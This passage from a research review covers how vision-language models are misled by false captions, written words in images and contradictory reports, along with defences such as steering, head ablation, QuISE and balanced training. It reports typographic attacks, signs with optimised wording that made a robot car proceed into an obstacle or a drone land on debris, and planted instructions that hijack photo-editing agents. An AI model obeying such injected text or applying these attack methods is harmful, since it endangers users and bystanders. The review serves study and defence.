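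Hua and colleagues then grouped the internal vectors by similarity and checked whether the groups followed the pictures or the captions. On the tiny CIFAR-100 pictures, which Qwen2.5-VL often misreported, its vectors grouped by caption even when the question was about the image. On the larger photographs of Pascal VOC, they grouped by whichever source the question named. Across models, datasets and questions, the difference between the two groupings correlated with accuracy at 0.94. The vectors behind this figure come from the last layer, where the answer is nearly settled, so the correlation, like the final score gap, describes the outcome better than it explains it.

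Changing the model's attention heads provides stronger evidence. Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of individual heads in Qwen2.5-VL and found three types. Whatever the question, some heads push the model toward the image's answer and others toward the caption's. "Router" heads push it toward whichever source the question names. The table gives the model's accuracy after they multiplied the output of one head of each type by ten.

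| Head amplified | Image question, CIFAR-10 | Image question, Pascal VOC | Caption question, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| Router head | 44.5% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Image head | 47.5% | 96.3% | 55.0% |
| Caption head | 24.8% | 73.5% | 96.3% |

The router head is the most promising target because amplifying it helped with both questions on Pascal VOC, but on the bird pictures it lowered accuracy on caption questions from 78% to 73%. The researchers tested these heads in only one model. They chose them partly because amplifying them worked well on Pascal VOC, so the results on the other datasets are a better guide to how well amplification works.

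To name the right source, a model also has to keep track of which tokens came from the image. In their 2026 study of mismatched captions, Hua and colleagues found that a probe could separate image tokens from text tokens perfectly before the language model's first layer. When they removed or swapped the labels that mark the image and the caption in the prompt, three of the larger models still answered questions about the image well but fell to around chance on questions about the caption. Image tokens are distinctive enough to identify without a label, but a model needs the label to tell the caption from the other text in the prompt.

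False text in the question also seems to act through a few attention heads. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt overstates the number of objects in a picture, for example by asking for a description of four waterlilies when there are three. Models often corrected the number when there were few objects, but accepted it more often as the number of objects rose. In three models, removing a small set of heads without retraining reduced these errors by at least 40% and led the models to correct the prompt more often.

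### Restoring the image's answer

If the information is already in the model, strengthening it might correct the answer. Vankadaru and DuTell tested this by tripling how far their 20 heads' outputs departed from the average. In nine models, this corrected the answers in 12 to 33% of the conflicts where the models had followed the prior. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered three models by shifting the vectors of all tokens at one layer. One method adds the average difference between the vectors for recoloured and ordinary pictures. The other splits the vectors into many separate features, then strengthens those linked to the recoloured pictures and weakens those linked to the ordinary ones. The best settings raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points.

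Those gains look much smaller than 12 to 33%, mostly because the two papers calculate improvement differently. Vankadaru and DuTell report the share of errors that the change corrects, and don't count the correct answers it makes wrong. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report the net change over all pictures, most of which the models already got right. The table compares the two results using counts calculated from the published percentages.

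| Change | Model | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by features | LLaVA-1.5 | 6 of 41 | 0 of 252 | 2.0 points |
| Steering by features | InternVL2 | 14 of 48 | 3 of 245 | 3.8 points |
| Steering by average difference | Qwen2-VL | 11 of 34 | 1 of 259 | 3.4 points |
| Amplifying heads | LLaVA-1.5 | 8 of 57 | 3 of 143 | 2.5 points |
| Amplifying heads | Qwen2.5-VL | 5 of 35 | 3 of 165 | 1.0 point |
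| Amplifying heads | Emu3 | 20 of 61 | 6 of 139 | 7.0 points |

Steering corrected 15 to 33% of errors, almost the same range as amplifying the heads. Neither method corrected more than about a third of the errors in any model.

The data still differ in ways that probably favour steering. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues derived their adjustments from 200 recoloured objects and tested them on 293 more, so a single shift towards "unusual colour" could help with many of them. For each model, they also report whichever of five layers did best on the test pictures. Vankadaru and DuTell used a more varied set of odd scenes and tried the same heads on a second dataset, ViLP. There, amplifying the chosen heads beat amplifying random heads in only five of the nine models and made 3 to 12% of the correct answers wrong. The net effect ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7.3.

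The methods also intervene at different points in the model. In InternVL2, steering worked best at layer 3 and had almost no effect near the layer where the answer based on the image overtakes the one based on prior knowledge. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that steering has to happen before the two answers begin to compete. Vankadaru and DuTell intervened only at the last token, mostly in later layers. A proper comparison of early and late interventions would require testing both on the same models and images.

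A more serious problem is that steering may reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The steering test contained only recoloured objects, so a method that pushed every answer away from the prior would score well on it. Vankadaru and DuTell tried a related method on three LLaVA models, using yes/no questions about natural photographs. The method raised accuracy by 3 to 14 points when the photograph contradicted the answer the model gave without an image, but lowered it by 3 to 12 points when the photograph agreed with that answer. Overall accuracy fell slightly.

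To limit this damage, Vankadaru and DuTell amplified the heads only when a provisional answer from around the middle of the network favoured the prior. They used this test because, in the LLaVA models, the provisional answer at layer 20 of 32 already predicts the final choice fairly well. Of nine models, only Fuyu improved reliably on both datasets, by 3 points on one and 6 on the other.

### Whether captions and priors use the same pathway

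The evidence on depth and the steering results come from conflicts between image and prior, while the router heads and the waterlily test concern conflicts between image and text. In both kinds of conflict, probes can find the image's answer inside the model even when the model gives the other answer, and a few heads can change which answer it gives. These results don't show that the same heads are involved in both kinds.

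Vankadaru and DuTell ran the closest test, on three LLaVA models. They replaced each odd image with a sentence stating what it showed, such as that the bird on the pirate's shoulder is an eagle, so that text contradicted the prior instead. They then picked the 20 attention heads that contributed most to the answer the sentence supported. Between 6 and 10 of these were also among the top 20 heads for the image, compared with one or two expected by chance. Removing the text heads reversed 3 to 5% of the answers in which the image had overridden the prior, while removing the image heads reversed 9 to 16%. The overlap fell short of the threshold they had set in advance for calling the two sets of heads one shared circuit.

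This suggests that the heads that let text override a prior are partly different from those that let an image do so. It doesn't show what happens when the two conflict, because no item contained both an image and a sentence that contradicted it.

Results from Qwen2.5-VL also suggest a difference. The three heads that Hua and colleagues amplified are in layers 11, 13 and 19 of 28, whereas half of the 20 heads that Vankadaru and DuTell selected are in layer 26 or later. But Vankadaru and DuTell selected heads that contribute directly to the answer's score, which favours late layers, so the gap may be partly due to how each team searched. A direct test would be to give one model the same images with and without a false caption, and check whether the heads that push its answer away from the prior also push it away from the caption.

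## Misleading words written in the image

A false word written in a picture can change CLIP's vector for that picture, whereas a false caption can't. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat. CLIP then gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder reported another of their examples, in which CLIP mistook an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" for an iPod. OpenAI pointed out in its account of the research that these typographic attacks require only pen and paper.

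### Why a written word can outweigh the object

CLIP's training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its caption. A photograph of a pizza usually has a caption containing the word "pizza", and so does a photograph of a sign that reads "Pizza". The two images therefore end up with similar vectors, and the training separates the written word from the food only as far as the captions do.

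Goh and colleagues found that some of CLIP's neurons, the units of a network that each output a single number, respond both to an object and to text related to it. One neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so dollar signs on a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. CLIP may still have detected the dog, because it can only choose from the captions the user supplies, and these rarely include one that mentions both the dog and the dollar signs.

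The wording of misleading text affects accuracy much more than its appearance does. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) altered only the misleading words in 600 images and tested two models. The models averaged 57% accuracy with the original misleading words and 89% without them. Blurring, rotating, shrinking or fading the words, or changing the font, raised accuracy to only 65% on average. Garbling the words, removing them, or replacing them with nonsense or a vague term raised it to 87%.

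Garbling a word changes both its spelling and its meaning, so this test can't show which one a model responds to. To separate them, *Textural or Textual* (2025) introduces some word pairs with the same meaning but different spellings, and others with similar spellings but different meanings. It reports that information about spelling and information about meaning compete in a model's early layers.

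### Photographs with handwritten labels

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on 1,162 photographs. Nine people used their own phones to photograph objects in homes, shops and streets, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. The researchers made two more versions of each photograph, one with the writing covered in the note's colour and one with the same word in a computer font. The scene is the same in all three versions, so any difference in accuracy comes from the word.

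Each model chose between the object and the written word, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (the version in LLaVA) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
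| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. This average understates the drop for capable models because it includes some models with very little training. Six of these scored only 73 to 77% with or without the word, probably because they had never learned to read. Words in a computer font lowered accuracy by 36 points. Westerhoff and colleagues consider such words a reliable substitute for handwriting, but the larger drop suggests that the substitute exaggerates the harm to CLIP-type models.

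Seven of the models share one design and each processed about a billion image–text pairs in training, but their accuracy with the handwritten word ranged from 71% to 92%. The lowest score came from a model whose developers had kept only the pairs that OpenAI's CLIP rated as good matches. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this filter passes on CLIP's tendency to be misled by written words. This is plausible, since CLIP would give a high rating to a picture with its caption written on it.

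More training also seems to make models more vulnerable. A model of this design trained on DataComp data scored 80% after a billion pairs and 68% after 13 billion. Westerhoff and colleagues single out the LAION datasets as a source of weakness, but one of the LAION models in that comparison had processed 34 billion pairs, so the amount of training may explain part of its low score.

**Vision encoder.** SigLIP models, a later alternative to CLIP, averaged 76%, while CLIP models trained on the same data averaged 69%, though the comparison includes only two models of each type. Smaller image patches may also increase the risk, perhaps because they make small writing easier to read. Two otherwise similar models scored 75% with patches 32 pixels wide and 69% with patches 16 pixels wide. The size of a CLIP-type model made no clear difference.

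**Language model.** All the LLaVA models in the table use the CLIP encoder in the first row, which on its own picks the written word about two times in three. The language model can evidently offset some of that tendency. Westerhoff and colleagues attribute better resistance to larger language models, but resistance doesn't improve steadily with size. LLaVA did no better with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion, and its 34-billion version uses a different family of language model. Gemma 3 first got worse and then improved as its size increased.

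Giving LLaVA an encoder that better resists typographic attacks didn't make LLaVA itself more resistant to them, and adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference.

Some later models handle this test well. Lu and colleagues measured scores of 90% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 93% for LLaVA-OneVision-8B and 99% for GPT-4.1 mini on the handwritten words. The same models scored only 17%, 11% and 55% on another set of 4,662 images, for which a vision-language model had written misleading text to suit each picture. A random word on a sticky note is a mild attack by comparison. The false place names in SIGNPOST-Bench also misled models from 2026.

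### Reading when asked and ignoring otherwise

A model that ignored all writing would pass these tests, but it couldn't read a road sign or a medicine label. In *Read or Ignore?*, Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) built RIO-Bench to test whether models can read writing when they need to and ignore it when it misleads, using the same pictures for both. They took 3,166 test photographs from TextVQA, a dataset of questions about writing in photographs, and paired each with two questions. One comes from TextVQA and asks about the writing. The other asks which object is present and, in the version used here, offers four options.

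The researchers then added a misleading word to each photograph without covering the real writing. For an object question, the word named one of the wrong options. For a reading question, a language model made up a plausible wrong answer, such as "Go" where the correct answer was "Stop".

Misleading words written in the image lowered accuracy on object questions by 20 to 41 percentage points across six models, and on reading questions by 4 to 9 points. Accuracy fell most when the word named an object similar to the real one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 72% when the word named something quite different and 58% when it named something closely related.

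Waseda and colleagues also trained the models further using one of two sets, each with 16,000 examples containing misleading words. One set had only object questions, which teaches a model to ignore writing. The other had equal numbers of object and reading questions.

| Model | Further training | Object question | With misleading word | Reading question | With misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
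| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 92.5% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 49.7% |
| | Object questions only | 96.8% | 97.6% | 15.3% | 12.0% |
| | Both | 97.2% | 97.0% | 53.2% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 96.1% | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| | Object questions only | 97.9% | 98.7% | 68.5% | 60.9% |
| | Both | 98.1% | 98.7% | 84.1% | 85.1% |

Training on object questions alone almost eliminated the errors on those questions, but LLaVA lost most of its reading ability as a result. Balanced training reduced these errors about as much and preserved nearly all of that ability.

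The object scores may overstate the model's robustness, though. After balanced training, Qwen3-VL-8B did better with a misleading word than without one, and it did best (99.4%) with the words that had previously been the most harmful. The added word always names a wrong option, so the model may have learned to rule that option out. The added words also share one font in training and testing, which could help the model recognise them as additions. Handwritten or more natural-looking words would be a harder test.

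Waseda and colleagues found that updating only Qwen2.5-VL's language model raised accuracy on object questions about images with misleading words from 66% to 98.5%, while updating only its vision encoder lowered it to 62%. This makes sense because the encoder normally processes the picture without access to the question, which determines whether the writing is needed.

*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes instructions. Misleading words reduced the accuracy of ordinary encoders on ImageNet to 48%. Instructing the new encoder to ignore the text made it more resistant.

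Prompting was less reliable than training. Waseda and colleagues tested a prompt from *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) that makes a model reason about the picture before answering. When images contained misleading words, the prompt raised Qwen2.5-VL's object score from 66% to 76% but lowered Qwen3-VL's from 72% to 64%. Both models also lost 12 to 13 points on ordinary reading questions, and the extra reasoning doubled the time they took to answer.

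### Defences for CLIP

Most earlier defences were designed for using CLIP to classify objects, a task that rarely requires reading. They act at different points between the pixels and the final score.

**Separating written from visual concepts.** Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) learned a matrix that projects CLIP's vectors into a space with less information about written words. The projected vectors can still match a picture of a dog to the caption "a photo of a dog", but they are less useful for reading words in the image. Waseda and colleagues criticise this kind of approach because it resists misleading words by suppressing all text.

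Defense-Prefix (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) adds a learned token before each class name in the captions, so that a caption's vector matches pictures of the object better than pictures of its written name. The image encoder stays the same, so the method loses little accuracy on ordinary pictures. But it needs a list of class names, which a model like LLaVA doesn't use when it answers an open question.

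**Fine-tuning and averaging weights.** PAINT, a method by Ilharco and colleagues (2022), first trains CLIP further on the task it should improve at, such as classifying labelled pictures that contain misleading words. This can damage other abilities, so the method then mixes the old and new weights:

final weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α = 1 it is fully fine-tuned. Values in between give up some resistance to keep more of the model's general performance. This method requires labelled examples, as learning a prefix does, but it also changes the model's own weights.

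**Switching off attention heads.** Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the parts of CLIP that carry written words. They trained probes on the summary vector, which collects information from all the image patches. Information about the object built up gradually through the layers, while information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half. To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated for each head

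text score = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

The researchers blocked attention heads from writing to the summary vector one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring head. They kept each change only if it helped the model handle images with misleading words, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. This blocked 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and no more than about a tenth in any model.

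The method raised accuracy on ImageNet pictures with added words by 17 to 22 points. On photographs of skin lesions, misleading words had lowered a diagnostic model's accuracy from 84% to 62%, and the method brought it back up to 81%. But the method also made models worse at recognising single words. Their accuracy on that task fell by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model and on how many words it had to choose from.

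In the same study, Hufe and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, which was to find the writing with a text detector and blur it before CLIP processed the picture. This beat Dyslexify for all five models, by 2 to 11 points, and hardly affected ordinary pictures. But the detector has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify changes the model only once.

Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat their method, because an attacker can calculate the best change to each pixel but not the best word to write. An attacker could still try many words, fonts and positions and keep whichever worked.

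**Finding the heads with random directions.** Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, offer a faster way to choose the heads. They generate random directions in the space of each head's output, expecting that some will happen to line up with written words. For each direction, they calculate how much a patch contributes:

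contribution = attention to the patch × (strength of the direction in the patch − strength in the head's output)

An attention head gets a high score when the image patches with writing contribute much more than the other patches. The method then switches off heads that score well above the others in their layer. It uses 1,280 images with added text, doesn't require labels for the objects in them, and takes less than a minute per model.

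Liu and colleagues compared three of the defences on five CLIP encoders. The table gives average accuracies on three sets of pictures: RTA-100, which has 1,000 pictures with misleading words; ImageNet pictures to which they added realistic signs; and ordinary ImageNet pictures.

| Defence | RTA-100 | ImageNet with added signs | Ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
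| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 67.0% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Random directions | 71.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Dyslexify, which had fewer images for choosing heads than in its original tests, where it averaged 68.5% on RTA-100. The new method still scores higher.

These gains largely disappear in full vision-language models. When Liu and colleagues switched off heads in the encoders of seven such models, accuracy on RIO-Bench's object questions with misleading words rose by 0.0 to 1.7 percentage points. They call these gains substantial, but they are far smaller than the 26 points that balanced training added to Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the same kind of question, even if a shortcut explains part of that increase.

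Hufe and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. Dyslexify protects CLIP's summary vector, but models like LLaVA also use the vectors of individual patches, which can still carry information about the written word. Liu and colleagues turned off the chosen attention heads for every patch, but this helped little, so other parts of the encoder probably carry that information too.

### Editing the words out of the picture

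QuISE, a method from Lu and colleagues, works without access to the model's weights. The model first lists the writing in the picture and picks out any that might affect its answer, while a text detector locates the writing. The system then makes two copies of the picture and replaces the selected writing with a different irrelevant word in each. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, the system uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer for the original picture.

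The second copy helps when the answer depends on the writing in the picture. If the question is about a price and the copies contain two unrelated words, the answers will often differ, so the system uses the original instead.

On 8,558 pictures with misleading words, QuISE raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 47% to 78% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 73% to 86%. In the four models tested, it corrected 68 to 75% of the errors that the words had caused and turned only about 1% of the correct answers into wrong ones. QuISE did not lower accuracy in the three models that were also tested on ordinary pictures of aircraft, food and other objects.

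QuISE impairs reading more than these figures suggest. On questions that require reading the text in an unaltered picture, Qwen2.5-VL kept only 80% of its original score. QuISE changes an answer only when both edited copies produce the same new one, so the model must often have given the same wrong answer for both after the real text was gone. With a single edited copy and no check for agreement, it kept only 40%. QuISE also needs several extra calls to the model for each picture, so it suits occasional high-stakes questions better than live video.

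### How this differs from a false caption

A word on a sign reaches the language model through the vision encoder, but a caption does not. Switching off attention heads in the encoder or editing the picture therefore doesn't prevent a false caption from misleading the model.

Defences against false captions could make signs with false words more effective at misleading models. For example, amplifying the image head that Hua and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-VL might also amplify the effect of a misleading word in the image. Telling a model to trust the image over the text has a similar problem, because the word on the sign is both image and text.

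Deng and colleagues found that accompanying text influences models more when it seems relevant to the question, and Lu and colleagues found the same for words in pictures. When Lu and colleagues replaced misleading words with ones unrelated to the question, accuracy came close to its level without the attack, whether or not the new words fitted the picture. The language model may therefore process relevance similarly in both cases, so training it to ignore misleading signs might also help with captions. But Lee and colleagues found that the same passage can affect a model quite differently as text and as a picture, so success with signs doesn't guarantee success with captions.

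## What goes wrong in use

False text does harm only if it appears in a real task, not just a benchmark, the model follows it, and no person or other program catches the mistake. Researchers have measured how often models follow false text in settings close to real use, such as phishing detection, radiology and driving. They have mostly not measured how often such text appears or how often people or other programs catch the mistakes, so the harm is plausible but has not been measured.

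### Phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to steal passwords. A detector can catch it by identifying the imitated brand and comparing the page's address with the brand's official one. Deng and colleagues asked models to identify the brand on 2,500 pages from a screenshot and up to 5,000 characters of text from the page's HTML. They added an invented brand, MobrisPremier, to the HTML. A detector that accepted this brand would have no official address to compare. Visitors rarely look at a page's HTML, so a phisher could add such text without making the page less convincing.

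| Model | Accuracy, screenshot alone | Accuracy, false brand name in the HTML | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 89.8% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 90.2% | 90.2% | 1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 89.7% | 86.5% | 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.8% | 84.8% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku | 84.4% | 78.7% | 6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 66.3% | 53.5% | 23% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 83.0% | 60.0% | 41% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 78.6% | 55.3% | 59% |
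| Phi-3.5 | 84.4% | 60.7% | 50% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 87.4% | 41.4% | 60% |

Molmo lost more than half its accuracy on the phishing pages, although it had identified brands from the screenshot almost as well as GPT-4o. But on math problems with figures, it kept a larger share of its accuracy than any other open model. Qwen2-VL-7B lost 3 points on the phishing pages and 35 on ordinary photographs. GPT-4o lost no accuracy on the phishing pages but 18 points on the math problems.

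The cue-combination rule of Barua and colleagues may explain why the same model can resist misleading text in one task and follow it in another. On a phishing page, the image provides strong evidence because the logo is usually easy to read, while the misleading text is weak evidence because the HTML often still contains the real brand's name. The model's prior also favours Adobe over a company that doesn't exist, and the instructions, which favoured the screenshot, may also have helped. On the math problems, GPT-4o answered only 59% correctly from the figure alone, so a false description could mislead it more easily. Deng and colleagues didn't measure these factors separately, so how much each contributed is unclear.

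Unaltered text from real phishing pages can also lower accuracy. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, Ji and Kim (2025) collected 19,131 such pages and had models identify the brand either from the screenshot alone or from the screenshot, address and HTML together. The extra text made little difference to GPT-4.1 (94.0% to 91.8%) or Gemini 2.0 Flash (94.5% to 93.7%), but Llama fell from 89.3% to 74.2% and Janus from 80.0% to 49.3%. Not all of this comes from contradictions, since long or garbled text can also distract a model. Adding only the address lowered Llama's accuracy further, to 63.5%. Ji and Kim recommend relying on the screenshot and using the HTML only when the screenshot doesn't contain enough information.

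A model that misidentifies a page's brand may still recognize the page as phishing. With all three inputs, GPT-4.1 misidentified the brand on 8% of the phishing pages, but when asked whether a page was phishing, it called only 1% of them benign, while Llama called 29% benign.

### Chest X-rays with the wrong report

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses in a medical test. The researchers used 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half showing exactly one of five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs. They gave eight models an X-ray with a report and asked, as a yes-or-no question, whether the X-ray was abnormal. They then replaced either the report or the X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. They also tested the models with the X-ray alone and with the report alone.

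| Model | Matching X-ray and report | Report replaced | X-ray replaced | Report only | X-ray only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% | 68% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 81% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78% | 20% | 78% | 78% | 50% |

A model that ignored the X-ray would score about 83% with the right report and 17% with one supporting the opposite diagnosis, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost exactly that. Ignoring the X-ray also explains the high score of 82% when the X-ray was replaced. Restrepo and colleagues counted the original patient's diagnosis as correct, so the models scored well by repeating the report even though the new X-ray showed the opposite. If a hospital attached the wrong X-ray, these models would usually give the same answer as they would with the right one.

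Training on medical data helped only slightly. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, fell from 76% to 28% when given the wrong report. An instruction to prioritise the image made no meaningful difference to any of the models.

Restrepo and colleagues report that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, which would mean that at least 78% of its correct answers became wrong. They put that share at 62%, which doesn't fit the two accuracies.

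As with captions, following the report is sensible if it is usually right. GPT-5 scored 83% with the matching report and 67% from the X-ray alone. If a share r of reports came from patients with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy would be

accuracy = 0.83 − 0.65 × r

This figure stays above 67% until about a quarter of the reports are wrong, and accidental mix-ups are surely much rarer than that. The more serious problem is that GPT-5 did no better with the X-ray and report together than with the report alone, so a hospital that used it for a second opinion would mostly get the report's conclusions back, including any mistakes.

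The strongest models resisted irrelevant text. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented earlier reports that pointed towards the opposite answer, most of them about other parts of the body. With all five, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 79% to 66%, while GPT-5 fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro from 86% to 85%. The correct current report was still in the prompt, so this test was easier than one that replaces it.

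### Misleading signs and web pages

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether printed signs could mislead a small robot car that took its commands from a vision-language model. They put another vehicle in the car's path, so the right command was to stop, and placed a sign on or beside that vehicle, having searched in advance for wording and colours that misled the model. GPT-4o wrongly gave the command to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign beside it. InternVL2.5-8B's rate rose from 17% without a sign to 54% with the sign on the obstacle and 42% with the sign beside it. In one example, GPT-4o's reasoning included the risk of a collision, but it still gave the command to proceed.

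The researchers scored commands based on photographs from the car's camera, and a car with a separate automatic brake might have stopped anyway. In a drone simulation, they followed the model's decisions through to the landing. The drone always chose a clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs when that roof had a misleading sign.

Plainer text had much less effect in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which added written instructions to pictures given to seven models acting as photo-editing or household-robot agents. Some instructions were misleading, such as one telling a robot to drop what it was holding. Others were useful, such as a notice that a microwave was out of use. Without any defence, the agents followed 0 to 12% of the misleading instructions, but five of the seven also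 followed less than 10% of the useful ones. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions but only 4% of the useful ones, which would be a problem for a robot that has to obey warning signs.

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that vision-language models often gave confident driving recommendations even after researchers removed the images. A correct recommendation is therefore weak evidence that a model used the images.

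Web agents, which click and type on a user's behalf, also face deceptive pages. The best of three agents in *WAREX* (2025) clicked on malicious pop-ups 87% of the time. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), GPT-5.1 resisted pop-ups and banners but consistently failed to detect price changes and redirects to another domain. These tests cover deception in general, and the false text needn't contradict an image, but they suggest that a model's resistance to conspicuous tricks poorly predicts how it handles subtler ones.

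### Accidents and attacks

An average over random false captions gives a fair idea of the harm from accidents, but an attacker can keep trying until something works. Suppose that a model follows 5% of misleading signs and that an attacker can try 20 of them on a copy of the model. If each had an independent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Similar signs tend to succeed or fail together, so real attempts aren't independent and the true figure could be much lower. The 5% average would still understate the risk.

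Chang and colleagues found the same gap. They tried seven methods of presenting misleading instructions to a photo-editing agent based on GPT-4o. The agent followed 14% of the instructions on average, but 29% with the most effective method. For instructions that tried to replace the user's task with a different one, the rate rose from 2% with plain text to 51%. The agent followed only 5% of instructions overall with the most elaborate method, so a test that used only that method would have made the agent look safe.

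In Burbano and colleagues' drone task, signs without specially selected wording misled GPT-4o 6% of the time, even with optimised colours. Selecting the wording raised this to 26% with a plain design and 73% with an optimised one. The same signs worked 71% of the time on pictures not used in the search, so an attacker wouldn't need to know exactly what the camera would capture.

GPT-4o resisted a single invented brand in Deng and colleagues' test, but they didn't search for the most damaging text, so the result doesn't show that the model would resist a phisher who tested many versions of a page. Zhang and colleagues came closer to an attack by arguing for the wrong option that models found most convincing, but they didn't search for the best argument for each question either.

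An attacker can also target a particular patient. Accidental mix-ups might affect one X-ray report in thousands, which would hardly change a hospital's average accuracy. But an attacker who could alter that patient's report would create a contradiction every time, and the expected accuracy for that patient would be closer to GPT-5's 18% than to its 83%.

### Safeguards and realistic conflicts

Deployed systems can add checks that these tests leave out. Chang and colleagues had one model extract the instructions written in a scene and another decide whether the agent should follow them or the user. With both models in place, none of the seven agents followed more than 3.3% of the misleading instructions, and six followed at least 90% of the useful ones. The seventh, based on a small DeepSeek model, followed only 38% of the useful ones. An attacker could also try to mislead the checking models,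 but would then have to get past them as well as the agent.

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a phishing detector that summarises the page, determines whether it asks for login details and then identifies the brand from the image or the text. A false brand name could still mislead the last step, but the system would already have detected the request for login details.

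When a report contradicts an X-ray, a medical system could refer the case to a doctor. Restrepo and colleagues allowed only yes or no answers, so their results don't show how often GPT-5 would have questioned the report if it could. The best models in CLASH reported most false captions without a hint. False medical reports may be harder to catch, since GPT-5's 67% accuracy from X-rays alone suggests that it often couldn't have identified them. Using a stronger model doesn't reliably solve the problem, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best with matching reports but about as badly as the small open models with wrong ones.

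Artificial conflicts also differ from real ones. Radiology reports contain errors because speech recognition fails and radiologists get tired, according to *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*. Such errors may change only a word or a measurement, so they should usually do less damage than a report with the opposite diagnosis, but they may also be harder to notice. Some systems, however, are designed to retrieve other patients' whole reports as background, and these can include findings absent from the current X-ray, according to *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation* (2025).

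Hospitals could use a language model to check reports before anyone relies on them, but the evidence is mixed. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports* cites earlier work in which GPT-4 detected errors about as well as board-certified radiologists. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* reports failures by two later models that received no worked examples. A checker that has only the text could not catch a well-written report attached to the wrong patient. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) covers checkers that also use the X-ray, including some that receive the output of a separate image classifier as text. The classifier provides evidence from the image without relying on a vision-language model to extract it, but it can also be wrong.

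## What adversarial training on pixels fixes and what it leaves

Adversarial training works well against attacks that make tiny changes to an image's pixels. There are good reasons to doubt that it also protects models from false captions and misleading signs, though the direct evidence is limited.

### How one training step works

Let x be a photo of a dog, y the right answer ("dog") and L the loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Adversarial training looks for the model weights θ that solve

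min over θ of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with every pixel change in δ at most ε

Here f_θ is the model, δ is the attacker's change to the image, and ε is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 4.

Each training step has two halves. In the first, the weights stay fixed while a search looks for a damaging δ. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, moves every value a little in the harmful direction, and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget:

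δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(gradient of L with respect to δ), −ε, +ε)

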